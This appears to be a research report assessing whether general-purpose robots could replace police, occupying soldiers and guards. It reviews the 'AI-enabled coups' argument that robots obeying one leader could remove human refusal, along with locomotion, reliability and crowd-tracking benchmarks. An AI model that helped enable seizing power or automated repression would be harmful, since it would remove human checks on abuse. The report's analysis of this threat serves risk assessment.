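# Readiness of General-Purpose Robots for Policing, Occupation and Guard Duty

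## What enforcers do and what a robot would need to replace them

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different tasks in places built for people, such as streets, houses and prisons, unlike an industrial robot that welds car bodies, which repeats one task in a place engineers have prepared for it. Companies and governments are developing general-purpose robots for factories and warehouses, and for the work of enforcers, meaning the police officers, occupying soldiers and guards who patrol, search, arrest and hold ground for a state. How much of that work the robots can do is partly an engineering question, but it is also a political question because human enforcers can refuse an order.

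*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, builds on that power of refusal. It argues that even dictators depend on other people, and that soldiers' reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has long limited what a leader could do. Robots that fully replaced soldiers could run on software that gives one person's orders priority, and a leader with enough of them could seize or keep power without persuading anyone. This may take far fewer robots than a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those could keep the rest from intervening. In an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that a loyal tenth would be enough if the other nine tenths stood aside. He also described a president ordering machines to clear a protest that the army would not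 have cleared for him. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) had already pointed out that a leader who could automate repression would no longer need a large police force or militia, and so would have a strong motive to pursue the technology.

Sceptics reply that machines able to do this work do not exist yet. Davidson and his co-authors partly agree, writing that robots will need significant technological progress before they match people at all tasks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, expects the dexterity of robots in real use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to stand near without new kinds of mechanical system. Internet Governance Project's *From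 Substitution to Augmentation* (2025) contrasts simulated dogfights, in which AI has beaten experienced pilots, with ground combat, where some analysts think confusion and chance will defeat any machine. Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that even total war against an equal opponent would leave some technical and industrial barriers to military AI in place.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) are less doubtful in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. They think someone could plausibly build a generally capable robot in the near future, though many problems remain. They worry about robots being hijacked rather than about rulers using them, but the combination they single out as dangerous applies to both: general AI, high mobility, dexterous hands and enough computing power on board.

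Much of this disagreement is about timing. The coup argument depends on robots that can replace soldiers, and the sceptics mostly deny that such robots are close. Testing whether they are close requires breaking the enforcer's job into parts.

### Seven enforcement tasks

The work of police, occupying troops and guards comes down largely to seven tasks, which make very different demands on a body.

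| Task | Example | Movement | Perception | Hands | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe and report | A guard walks a prison corridor and reports a fight | Level floors, some stairs | Telling a fight from horseplay | Almost none | Whole shifts, every day |
| Instruct | An officer at a traffic stop tells the driver to get out | Little | Understanding speech, noticing refusal | Taking and returning papers | Minutes, many times a shift |
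| Pursue | An officer chases a suspect on foot | Sprinting, sharp turns, fences | Keeping track of one person who drops out of view | Gripping a fence, then a person | Minutes at near-full effort |
| Enter and search buildings | Soldiers search a house for weapons | Stairs, clutter, crouching | Finding hidden people and things in unknown rooms | Doors, drawers, mattresses | Minutes to hours |
| Search and restrain a person | An officer handcuffs a suspect | Keeping balance while someone pulls | Feeling objects through clothing, noticing injury | Holding firmly without crushing | Minutes at full strength |
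| Contain a crowd | A police line holds back a protest | Standing firm against pushing | Telling an attacker from someone who stumbled | Holding a shield, pulling a person out | Hours |
| Hold a post | Soldiers staff a checkpoint | Standing, short walks | Checking faces, papers and vehicles | Opening bags and car boots | Day and night, in all weather |

Police work is physically light for most of a shift. A patrol officer in Pendleton, Oregon, sits in a vehicle for about 40% of the day and stands or walks on patrol for about 30%, usually covering 500 feet or less at a time, according to the City of Pendleton's *Job Analysis*. *Re-Evaluation of the Physical Abilities Readiness Evaluation* (Anderson and Plecas, 2019) describes police work as primarily sedentary, with frequent short bursts of near-maximal effort. This pattern suits a battery-powered robot, which could idle between incidents,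 but it would always need enough charge for an unexpected struggle.

Enforcers work in awkward surroundings even on quiet days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Protective service occupations* gives 2024 US figures for a group that includes firefighters and lifeguards as well as police and guards. About 65% of these workers must climb stairs or ramps, 67% must work in low postures such as crouching, and 33% work around crowds. They stand for 58% of the working day, and nine in ten spend some time outdoors.

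Pursuit is the task for which police forces have the clearest measure. In 1985, California POST, the state commission that sets police training standards, had 1,625 officers log their physical activity for eight weeks. Its *Patrol Officer Job Demands* reports that the median run was 161 yards and that officers met obstacles 60% of the time, mostly fences, walls, shrubs and vehicles. Police Chief Magazine's *Focus on Officer Wellness* notes that a chase that feels very long may cover less than 100 yards. Distance is therefore the easy part, and the graduation test in California Highway Patrol's *Physical Performance Program Procedures* (2025) reflects this. Cadets run a 99-yard course with sharp turns and a 34-inch obstacle to vault, climb a six-foot chain-link fence and a six-foot solid one, drag a 165-pound dummy 32 feet, and run 500 yards. They must complete all five events to pass, so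 a robot that could only run fast on a track would fail.

Restraint is harder to stage and matters more. Struggling with someone who resisted was the most common physical activity in the 1985 logs, accounting for half of all instances. Officers typically faced one person weighing about 165 pounds who pulled away, wrestled, hit or kicked. That person was drunk or drugged in 62% of cases. The struggle lasted over three minutes on average, and a third of the time the officer had no help. In more than half of all physical incidents, officers reported that failure would probably have injured them or somebody else. Canada's federal police independently reached a similar view of the job, and their new fitness test includes a foot chase and the physical control of an uncooperative person, both in full uniform (Poland, 2022, *New RCMP fitness test will better reflect demands of police work*).

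Most people seem to let an officer handcuff them. In 1992, California POST had training officers record the activities of 377 trainees in five city departments, and the yearly rate came to about 80 handcuffings per officer and about 10 uses of locks, grips or holds. A robot that could handcuff only people who don't resist might therefore manage most arrests, but an officer seldom knows beforehand which arrest will turn violent. Both this survey and POST's 1998 survey are old and cover patrol in one American state, not a hostile occupation, although the later one found that the core tasks had stayed stable for twenty years.

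Guarding requires the same strength. Guards mostly watch, but they sometimes have to break up a fight. In 2025, 37% of correctional officers had jobs that required a "heavy" level of strength, compared with 6% of all civilian workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The tasks also depend on one another. A driver obeys an instruction at a traffic stop partly because the officer could arrest him, and drivers stop at a checkpoint because someone there can deal with a car that does not. A robot that can observe and instruct, but cannot pursue or restrain, depends for its authority on the people who will come if it calls. A ruler who bought thousands of these robots would need fewer watchmen but would still need people to pursue and restrain.

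### Robot bodies and human control

Three kinds of robot are candidates for this work. A humanoid has two arms and a roughly human shape, usually on legs but sometimes on wheels. In principle it can use the stairs, doors and tools that people use. A quadruped, often called a robot dog, walks on four legs and is steadier, but it has no hands unless the maker adds an arm. A ground robot runs on wheels or tracks and can carry heavy loads, but a fence or a cluttered staircase can stop it.

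*Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025) lists wheeled movement, navigation around moving obstacles and the tracking of human body motion as ready for use. It lists four-legged and adult-sized two-legged walkers that are safe around people as still in development, along with hands that have a tenth of human dexterity. By this account, the parts a robot needs to observe people are mature, but those it needs to restrain them are not. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports that Brooks would not go within three feet of a humanoid, because its powerful machinery becomes dangerous when it loses its balance. Handcuffing someone requires getting closer than that. A ruler who did not care about injuries could ignore this danger, but a robot that fell would still lose its hold on the prisoner.

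Who controls a robot matters more to the coup argument than what kind of body it has. Under teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance. Under supervised autonomy, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Lawfare describes Chinese police robots of roughly this kind, which follow a wanted person until officers arrive. Under full autonomy, the robot carries out an order with nobody watching.

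A teleoperated robot still needs a human enforcer, who works from a console. He sees the protesters on a screen and chooses whether to push the line forward, and he can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. The payroll does not shrink either, because each active robot occupies an operator, and a post held day and night needs several shifts of them. But the operator is out of danger and does not meet his neighbours face to face, and a government could recruit him from another region or country, all of which might make refusal less likely. Teleoperation also creates a new weakness, because the robot stops working as an enforcer if it loses its radio link. This matters in a contested environment, where opponents try to jam, deceive, capture or destroy the robot.

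With supervised autonomy, the main question is how many robots one person can supervise. If one person can watch ten, a thousand robots need a hundred supervisors at any moment, and a ruler can pick a hundred loyal people more easily than a thousand. But someone who can watch ten robots on a quiet night may not be able to do so in a riot, when all ten need help at once. Only full autonomy removes the human check entirely, and this is the case that most concerns Forethought.

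### How success rates compound

Robot makers and researchers often report how frequently a machine succeeds at one action, such as opening a door. Enforcement tasks are chains of actions. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the task fails as soon as any step fails, then the probability of completing *n* steps in a row is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

Suppose a house search takes 20 steps, such as finding the door, working the handle, crossing the threshold and looking behind the sofa. If a robot succeeds at each step 96% of the time, it completes 44% of searches. At 99% per step it completes 82%, and at 99.9% it completes 98%. To complete 95% of searches, it needs a success rate of about 99.7% per step.

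The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the robot can't recover from a failure. If the robot notices each failed step and gets one more attempt with the same odds, the success rate per step rises from 96% to 99.84%, and the 20-step search succeeds 97% of the time. Human officers also rely on being able to recover, and in the California logs they had help in about two thirds of their struggles. But some failures allow no second attempt. A suspect who has broken free is gone, and a robot that has fallen downstairs may not get up. Opponents also make it doubtful that failures are independent. Once someone finds that a blanket over the cameras defeats one robot, others can do the same to every robot of that model.

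Small failure rates also add up across a force. At the California rate of 80 handcuffings per officer per year, 10,000 robots that each succeeded 99% of the time would fail about 8,000 times a year. Human officers also fail at some handcuffings, so the fair comparison is with their failure rate.

Brooks's rule of thumb is that reaching 99.9% reliability takes ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration, and each additional nine takes ten more. These figures apply to the whole task, so a 20-step task needs about 99.995% reliability per step to reach 99.9% overall. The rule is based on Brooks's long career rather than a dataset, and most of that career came before AI began progressing at its current rate, so the rule may overestimate the time needed.

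### Four grades of evidence

Claims about robots vary widely in how much evidence supports them. The weakest grade is a maker's claim, which is a company's statement about its own product with no published test. Such a claim may be true, but the company has a financial interest in making it.

In a staged demonstration, the robot really performs, on video or before an audience. But the maker chooses the room, the task and which take to show, and may not disclose how many attempts failed or whether a person was steering. A demonstration can prove that a movement is possible, but it gives no value for *p*. Most humanoid videos also show nobody standing near the robot, as Deccan Herald notes, an omission that matters especially for policing.

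A measured test has a task and conditions fixed beforehand, and a count of failures. The cadets' timed fence test is an example for people, but humanoids have no settled equivalent. *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, treats classification, stability and interaction with people as matters for future standards. The Humanoids 2025 Workshop (2025) in Seoul listed as open questions how to measure stability and manipulation, and whether to judge humanoids against people or other industrial robots. Scores from different humanoid tests may therefore not be comparable.

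The strongest grade is service in the field, where the robot does the job for a customer or a unit over weeks or months, among people who have not rehearsed. Getting there from a demonstration can take decades. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robot taxis in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, but on a recent trip one of them still failed to take him to his house.

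Even field service is evidence only about the task the robot performed and the level of control it operated under. A year of patrolling a shopping centre with an operator on call is good evidence of how well a robot observes and reports, but no evidence of whether it can handcuff someone who resists.

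## Walking through buildings, stairs and rubble, from the 2015 DARPA finals to 2026

A robot that cannot cope with stairs and clutter cannot pursue anyone far or search a house. The finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, held in Pomona, California, in June 2015, provide the clearest record of how badly humanoids once handled such obstacles. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had started the contest after the Fukushima nuclear accident, hoping for robots that could enter places too dangerous for people.

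### The 2015 finals

At the 2015 DARPA finals, each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, get past rubble and climb a short flight of stairs. Teams had two attempts, with no tether to catch a falling robot and a radio link that repeatedly slowed to a very low data rate, according to Scientific American. Operators pointed out targets and corrected footsteps remotely, while the robot's own software kept it balanced.

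Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. KAIST, from South Korea, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, and two American teams, IHMC and Tartan Rescue, took 50 and 55 minutes. The median team completed four tasks, and four teams completed none.

KAIST's humanoid won partly by walking as little as possible. It had wheels on its knees, so it could kneel and roll. Jun Ho Oh, who led the team, said of walking on two legs, "One single thing goes wrong, the result is catastrophic." According to IEEE Spectrum, the robot pushed through the debris on its knees in under five minutes. It then stood up and took almost seven minutes to climb the stairs, going backwards so that its knees would not hide the steps from its cameras.

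Most of the humanoids at the 2015 finals fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got back up, according to *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, which draws on the teams' own reports and the videos. The paper attributes much of this to the operators, since all of the top six teams made at least one serious operator error. But small surprises also caused failures. One robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by four centimetres. Behaviours that had worked perfectly in the laboratory became erratic on a supposedly identical course at a DARPA site. The paper notes that people hold on to things even when drunk, but no robot used the stair railing. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* reports that IHMC's robot finished its second run and then toppled during a victory lap, because falls on the previous day had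 damaged its hip.

Falls remained a problem for legged robots for years. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports that a NASA humanoid completed 19 of 33 timed runs of bomb-disposal tasks. Ten runs ended in falls, several because the robot stubbed a toe on a cinder block. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) reports that at the Avatar XPRIZE, a later contest for remotely controlled robots, the only humanoids that stayed upright were those whose builders had replaced the legs with wheels.

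### Motors that yield and controllers that learn

The first big change was in the motors. Many earlier robots used hydraulics, or small electric motors behind large gear reductions. A gearbox with ratio *N* multiplies a motor's turning force by *N*, but it multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by *N*². At 100 to 1 that is a factor of 10,000, so the leg is almost rigid when a foot hits a step too early, and something may break. At 10 to 1 the factor is only 100, and the leg yields to the impact. Sangbae Kim of MIT pioneered strong, lightly geared motors in his Cheetah robots. These motors also let a robot sense force cheaply, because the motor current is nearly proportional to the force at the joint.

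These motors made it practical to use a learned controller, a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint movements. It has replaced the equations engineers used to write, which treated a walking robot roughly as an upside-down pendulum. Researchers had tried reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, on robots before. But a robot with conventional motors "just breaks" whenever it makes a mistake, Kim told Quanta Magazine (*Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?*, 2026).

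Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, give a full account of how such training works, using the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid. Simulated robots attempt stairs, gaps, ramps and boxes. Fifty times a second, the network receives recent joint angles and speeds, the body's tilt, a commanded speed and direction, and a few small depth images. It then chooses a target angle *a* for each of 29 joints. The motor turns the target into a turning force:

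*τ* = *k*ₚ(*a* − *q*) − *k*_d *v*

Here *q* is the joint's actual angle, *v* is its speed, and *k*ₚ and *k*_d are constants. The joint therefore behaves like a damped spring, pulling harder the further it is from its target angle and yielding if something blocks it. The robot gains points for moving as commanded and staying upright, and loses them for sliding its feet or wasting energy. An attempt ends if the torso touches anything or tilts too far. The training program then adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely, and the robots try again.

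A success rate from simulation alone is weak evidence of how a robot will handle a real staircase. Simulated robots can learn to exploit flaws in their training. Some spin on the spot instead of crossing the obstacle. Others place their feet on the very edge of a step, which saves effort and is safe in a simulator but makes a real robot slip. Zhu and colleagues trained one version with a penalty for steps near edges and another without it. Both crossed a deep gap more than 99.9% of the time in simulation, but the real robot crossed it in 8 of 10 attempts when trained with the penalty and in 3 of 10 when trained without it.

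Developers narrow this difference by randomising the simulation. They vary the friction, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors, and sometimes shove it, so the network has to find a way of walking that works across the whole range. They also add noise, blur and missing patches to the simulated camera images. In *StairMaster* (2026), a robot dog climbed a staircase with open risers in 93% of attempts, but in only 50% when it had been trained without the camera noise.

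Cameras are the other main reason for the improvement. A "blind" controller uses only joint and balance sensors, so it can't detect a step until the robot hits it. A depth camera measures the distance to each point in view, and lidar does the same with laser pulses. *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports that on irregular outdoor stairs, a humanoid that could estimate the shape of the steps succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 20% for a blind one. Lidar maps become distorted when the robot moves quickly, so Zhu and colleagues fed depth images straight into the network instead.

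### How reliably robots now cross stairs and gaps

Lyu, Sun and colleagues published an unusually strong result for a humanoid in *STEP* (November 2026). Their Noetix E1 attempted each of five courses 20 times, using only its own sensors. An attempt succeeded if the robot got across without help and finished standing steadily. Several of the researchers work for Noetix, but this was a measured test. Zhu and colleagues gave the G1 ten attempts per course.

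Unitree's Go2, a small robot dog, made 30 attempts at each staircase in *StairMaster*. In *Robot Squid Game* (2026), the same model made ten attempts at each of three narrow tunnels, including a round one with a 20-centimetre radius. In *UEREBot* (2026), a four-legged robot made 200 attempts to reach a goal through clutter while dodging fast-moving obstacles.

| Robot | Course | Successes | Source |
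|---|---|---|---|
| E1 humanoid | 20 cm stairs, indoors | 20 of 20 | Lyu and colleagues |
| E1 humanoid | 40 cm platform | 20 of 20 | Lyu and colleagues |
| E1 humanoid | Stepping stones | 20 of 20 | Lyu and colleagues |
| E1 humanoid | 70 cm gap | 18 of 20 | Lyu and colleagues |
| E1 humanoid | 15 cm stairs, walking backwards | 20 of 20 | Lyu and colleagues |
| G1 humanoid | Stairs, up and down | 10 of 10 each way | Zhu and colleagues |
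| Go2 quadruped | Open stairs at 37° | 28 of 30 | *StairMaster* |
| Go2 quadruped | Open stairs at 55° | 19 of 30 | *StairMaster* |
| Go2 quadruped | Narrow tunnels | 21 of 30 | *Robot Squid Game* |
| Quadruped | Clutter and fast obstacles | 64% of 200 | *UEREBot* |

These results are far better than anyone had in 2015, but the samples are small. A robot with a true success rate of 86% would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 attempts in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), and one with a rate of 74% would have about the same chance of completing ten. So a robot could get a perfect score in these tests and still fail too often to climb stairs all day. The longest continuous walk that Zhu and colleagues report, over several staircases and flat floors, lasted four minutes.

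Harder stairs still produce more failures. The method that reached 93% on irregular outdoor stairs fell to 83% on steps 22 centimetres high, which were taller than any in its training. *Mind Your Steps* (2026) tested how accurately a humanoid could step on chosen footholds. On one set of straight stairs, its success rate fell from 95% with 8-centimetre steps to 12% with 13-centimetre steps, mostly because the foot caught the front of the step. Steps in homes are usually higher than 13 centimetres. The improved controller in *DPL* (October 2025) still stumbled in 4 of 10 trials on a ten-step flight, although a stumble is not necessarily a fall.

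Speed has improved more than reliability. *FastStair* (2026) reports that the LimX Oli, a full-sized humanoid, climbed 33 steps, or nearly two storeys, at the Canton Tower in Guangzhou in 12 seconds. That is quicker than many people would manage, but a single filmed climb is closer to a staged demonstration than to a measured test. On other terrain, the G1 ran at up to 2.5 metres per second, a jogging pace. It used a separate running controller that was not trained on stairs, and it had to stop and stand still before switching controllers.

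### Why four legs do better on rubble

A robot standing still stays up as long as its centre of mass is above the area its feet enclose. A quadruped walking slowly can keep three feet on the ground while the fourth tests the next foothold. A humanoid taking a step has only one foot down, and its weight is higher up. If a brick rolls away, the quadruped can often shift its weight to the other legs, but the humanoid must find a new foothold in a fraction of a second.

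Real rubble also moves when something steps on it. Atkeson and colleagues point out that a walker on rubble has to find footholds and also make them, by pressing loose material down until it holds. *Load-bearing Assessment for Safe Locomotion of Quadruped Robots on Collapsing Terrain* (2025) describes a quadruped that similarly pressed on loose rocks and on planks that might collapse before shifting its weight onto them. It crossed the rocks without using a camera. The method is slow, and the researchers leave faster walking to future work.

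Another quadruped, the ANYmal D, moved faster over piles of rubble that imitate collapsed buildings at search-and-rescue training sites. *Parkour in the Wild* (2025) reports that the robot had not trained on these piles and that it kept going when the ground shifted or its feet caught in steel wire. These demonstrations took place in realistic settings but have no published success rate. Even so, humanoids have few comparable demonstrations.

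Four-legged robots have not always had this advantage in practice. At the 2015 finals, some avoided both the rough ground and the stairs, while the humanoids that got that far chose the rough ground. Learned control has since helped both kinds of robot, and the difference may be shrinking. In *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025), a humanoid still relied on motion-capture cameras around the room and a ready-made model of the terrain. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) showed a quadruped completing a parkour course and a two-legged robot crossing a platform, a gap, a staircase and rough ground, both using the same control method.

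### Dark, wet and blocked stairs

Darkness affects robots less than it affects people, because lidar and many depth cameras supply their own light. Strong sunlight and shiny surfaces cause more problems because they leave holes in the depth image. A wet staircase can be both shiny and slippery. In *CReF* (2026), a humanoid kept walking despite large holes caused by reflections, and it climbed real 20-centimetre stairs in changing light. The ANYmal D coped with slippery ground. These are examples of success without counts of successes and failures, so they give no failure rate for wet stairs.

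Lyu and colleagues simulated a camera failure by freezing the depth image, so the robot had to continue with its last view. It still climbed every staircase and got down 84.5% of them, since one step is much like the next and the robot can feel its way. It failed every time on gaps and stepping stones. This suggests that throwing a blanket over a robot's head might not stop it on a clear staircase, but could well stop it if somebody has removed a few treads or piled furniture on the stairs.

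Moving obstacles cause trouble even when the camera works. Zhu and colleagues tested their robot only where nothing else moved, and its single camera faced forwards. The 64% success rate in *UEREBot* is a better guide to how a robot would perform in a stairwell where someone is throwing things, although it comes from a quadruped.

A person can also simply push the robot. A steady push *F* at height *h* begins to tip a rigid standing robot when

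*F* *h* > *m* *g* *d*

where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is gravity and *d* is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the edge of its feet. For a 35-kilogram humanoid pushed one metre up, with *d* at 10 centimetres, the limit is about 34 newtons, which is less than the weight of a four-litre bottle of water. Like a person, the robot has to lean into the push or take a step. Learned controllers are good at recovering with a quick step on a flat floor. On stairs the next foothold may be 20 centimetres lower, and in a crowd someone may be standing on it.

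Making the robot heavier would help it resist, but it would also make a fall more dangerous.

### Sprint records and unfamiliar buildings

The fastest humanoid robots now run 100 metres faster than any human has. On 25 August 2026, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, one finished in 8.86 seconds, against Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). The next day, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran it in 8.64 seconds. Its best time a year earlier was 21.50 seconds, according to Zhang, Tao and Sun's *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). In April, a humanoid that navigated by itself, rather than by remote control, ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026).

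The same Games showed how narrow this ability was. The robot that ran 8.86 seconds finished by hitting a padded barrier and falling over, with sparks flying from its waist. Only one team finished the 4 × 100 metre relay, and it took 4 minutes and 11 seconds, compared with about 35 seconds for four sprints at the record pace. The lanes were 2.1 metres wide, which is wider than many corridors, and a team member said that passing the baton was among the hardest parts because large robots could easily collide in them.

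A robot in a building has to base each step on what it has just seen, whereas on a track it can repeat almost the same stride over a surface and route its team knows beforehand. The E1's controller uses depth readings only up to two metres away, which gives it 0.8 seconds to respond to a step or a hole at 2.5 metres per second. At the sprinters' speed, it would have 0.17 seconds. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, said of a video of his own robot skipping down a pavement that it was not interacting with anything except the ground. Climbing stairs requires constant correction by sight, he explained in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025).

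In March 2026, Quanta Magazine asked two people who had worked on humanoids since the DARPA contest whether their robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, answered, "Not reliably." Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, said he didn't think the problem was "totally solved". A robot could probably handle a particular staircase, but handling any staircase or doorway was harder, partly because most humanoids still control the position of their limbs better than the force they apply.

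Later tests have weakened this answer without overturning it. The E1 succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts eight months later, and IHMC's newest humanoid gets through doors by itself in tens of seconds, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026). "Not reliably" now seems too pessimistic for an ordinary, dry, empty flight of stairs. But the E1 was tested on five prepared courses rather than in a variety of buildings. If it succeeded 98% of the time on every flight, it would complete ten in a row 82% of the time. At the 93% measured on irregular outdoor stairs, a robot would complete ten in a row only 48% of the time.

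### Falls near people

A legged robot that loses power falls over because it has to balance continuously, whereas a wheeled robot usually stops. Understanding AI (2026) describes several causes of such falls, including a dead battery, overheated motors and faults that appear only after long use. On a few of Agility's robots, a circuit board in the leg bent slightly with every step. After thousands of steps, crouching began to disconnect a cable, which made the leg fail and the robot fall. The cable reconnected when the robot stood up again, so the fault was hard to find.

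Agility keeps its working humanoids in enclosures, away from people. 1X has built a light, soft humanoid for homes, but the company will not accept families with young children into its testing programme. Neither precaution suits a robot enforcer, because an arrest cannot take place inside a safety cage, and a robot light enough to fall on someone harmlessly is also easier to knock down. The Atlas robots of 2015 weighed about 400 pounds, and Popular Science's *Twilight of the Bipeds* describes one staggering sideways towards a concrete barrier and collapsing. If a machine of that weight fell on a staircase, it would endanger anyone below, including the officers following it.

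### Pursuit and entry

A sprinting humanoid could cover the 147 metres of a typical California foot chase in about 13 seconds on a track. At the G1's top speed over rough terrain, it would need 59 seconds, and someone running at a moderate 5 metres per second would have covered twice that distance by then. Obstacles are a bigger problem. The platforms in these tests were at most 40 centimetres high, while California's police cadets have to vault more than twice that and then climb fences. Robots now have the power to do this, since one at the Beijing Games jumped 3.40 metres from a standing start, but they lack the ability to see a fence, choose how to cross it and land safely on ground they could not see beforehand. For now, a robot could plausibly catch a suspect in an empty car park, but would probably lose one who climbed over a garden wall.

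Robots are closer to being ready to enter buildings, at least if they only have to look around. A quadruped could climb the stairs of most buildings and send back pictures, and a humanoid could probably do the same where the stairs are clear. The G1's controller determines where each foot goes, but it follows a speed and direction that a person sends by remote control, so somebody still has to decide which room to enter unless other software does.

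A robot that falls or gets stuck may also need rescuing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot has limited ability to recover from failures. Atkeson and colleagues argued after the 2015 finals that a disaster robot is useless if people have to go in to rescue it. The same applies to a robot searching a house. If it gets stuck on the second floor of a hostile building, the commander must either abandon it or send in the soldiers it was supposed to replace.

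## Following one person through a dense crowd

A robot that could run and climb like a police cadet would still have to pick out the person it was chasing. To follow a man in a dark jacket along a packed shopping street, a robot with cameras at head height needs software that detects the people in each image, links those detections over time, and recognises the man when he reappears from behind someone else, a step researchers call re-identification.

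### From detection to re-identification

A detector is a neural network that draws a box around each person in a camera image or a cloud of lidar points. In a crowd, it may draw one box around two people, or miss a man when only his head and one shoulder are visible. Distant people are also harder to detect with lidar because they return very few points.

To link detections, most trackers predict where each person will be in the next frame, usually by assuming that speed and direction stay the same. They then choose the pairing of predictions and new detections that fits best overall. This works well while people are apart, but when two people cross, either pairing may fit, and the tracker can swap their identities. The mistake tends to last because the tracker then updates its record of the man's appearance with pictures of someone else. *FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026) reduces such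 errors by freezing the record while bodies overlap and checking for a swap afterwards. However, the full system processes only 0.6 frames per second in very dense crowds, so a man walking at an ordinary pace covers more than two metres between frames.

Re-identification relies mainly on appearance. A network converts each view of a person into a list of numbers, and its training makes lists from the same person similar and lists from different people dissimilar. Devchich, Akhtyamov and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, do this with lidar, using 128 numbers per person. They measure the angle between two lists *a* and *b*:

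similarity = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and the tracker accepts a match only at 0.7 or above. With a low threshold, the robot may follow another man in a dark jacket, but with a high one it may reject the right man because he has turned sideways or taken the jacket off.

Camera movement disrupts all of this. When a robot turns its head, everyone shifts across the image at once, and predictions based on steady walking miss. Software can estimate the camera's movement and subtract it. *Beyond the Survey* (2026) reports that this correction improved a standard tracking score by 11% on average in crowd videos from moving cameras, but slowed the trackers severely. Tracking is harder still from a robot that walks on legs. Deng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CylindTrack*, tested their tracker partly on QuadTrack, a set of videos from a robot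 dog whose gait shakes the camera up and down and blurs the picture.

### What a HOTA score measures

The usual score for trackers is Higher Order Tracking Accuracy, which researchers introduced in *HOTA* (2020). At a given threshold *α*, which sets how closely the tracker's box must overlap the true one, it is

HOTA(*α*) = √(DetA(*α*) × AssA(*α*))

Detection accuracy (DetA) is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct, missed and false detections. Association accuracy (AssA) measures how well the tracker keeps each person's detections under one identity. If DetA is 0.75 and AssA is 0.60, HOTA is √(0.75 × 0.60), or about 0.67. Published scores are HOTA values averaged over many thresholds and multiplied by 100.

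A tracker can earn a good HOTA score despite an error that would end a pursuit. Suppose it detects a man perfectly for 100 frames but gives him a new identity after frame 60. The first 60 detections each score 60/100 for association, and the last 40 each score 40/100. AssA is then 0.52 and HOTA is 0.72, which is higher than any of the benchmark scores below. But a robot ordered to follow the original identity would have lost the man after frame 60.

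### MOT20 and JRDB

*MOT20* (Dendorfer, Rezatofighi and colleagues, 2020) contains eight videos of three very crowded places, filmed from above. The test videos average about 116 pedestrians per frame, and the densest training video averages 195. The high viewpoint makes tracking easier because people block one another less when seen from above. The benchmark counts anyone who leaves the frame and returns as a new person, so it does not test the re-identification that a long pursuit requires.

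For *JRDB*, Martín, Patel and colleagues (2019) recorded a university campus from a human-sized robot on wheels. Their benchmark has 54 recordings totaling 64 minutes, and the robot was moving in 32 of the recordings. Frames average roughly 40 annotated people, though some scenes have more than 200. About a third of the annotations in the camera images mark people who are at least half hidden.

*BoostTrack++* (2024) has the highest MOT20 score in the table below, with *Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) and Ju and colleagues close behind. All the scores were measured on recordings, and the trackers did not have to steer a robot.

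| Benchmark | Viewpoint | Tracker | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOT20 | Elevated cameras | *BoostTrack++* | 66.4 |
| MOT20 | Elevated cameras | Ju and colleagues | 65.7 |
| MOT20 | Elevated cameras | *Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* | 65.2 |
| JRDB, lidar | Wheeled robot | Devchich and colleagues | 38.6 |
| JRDB, camera | Wheeled robot | Deng and colleagues | 31.1 |
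| QuadTrack, camera | Robot dog | Deng and colleagues | 33.7 |

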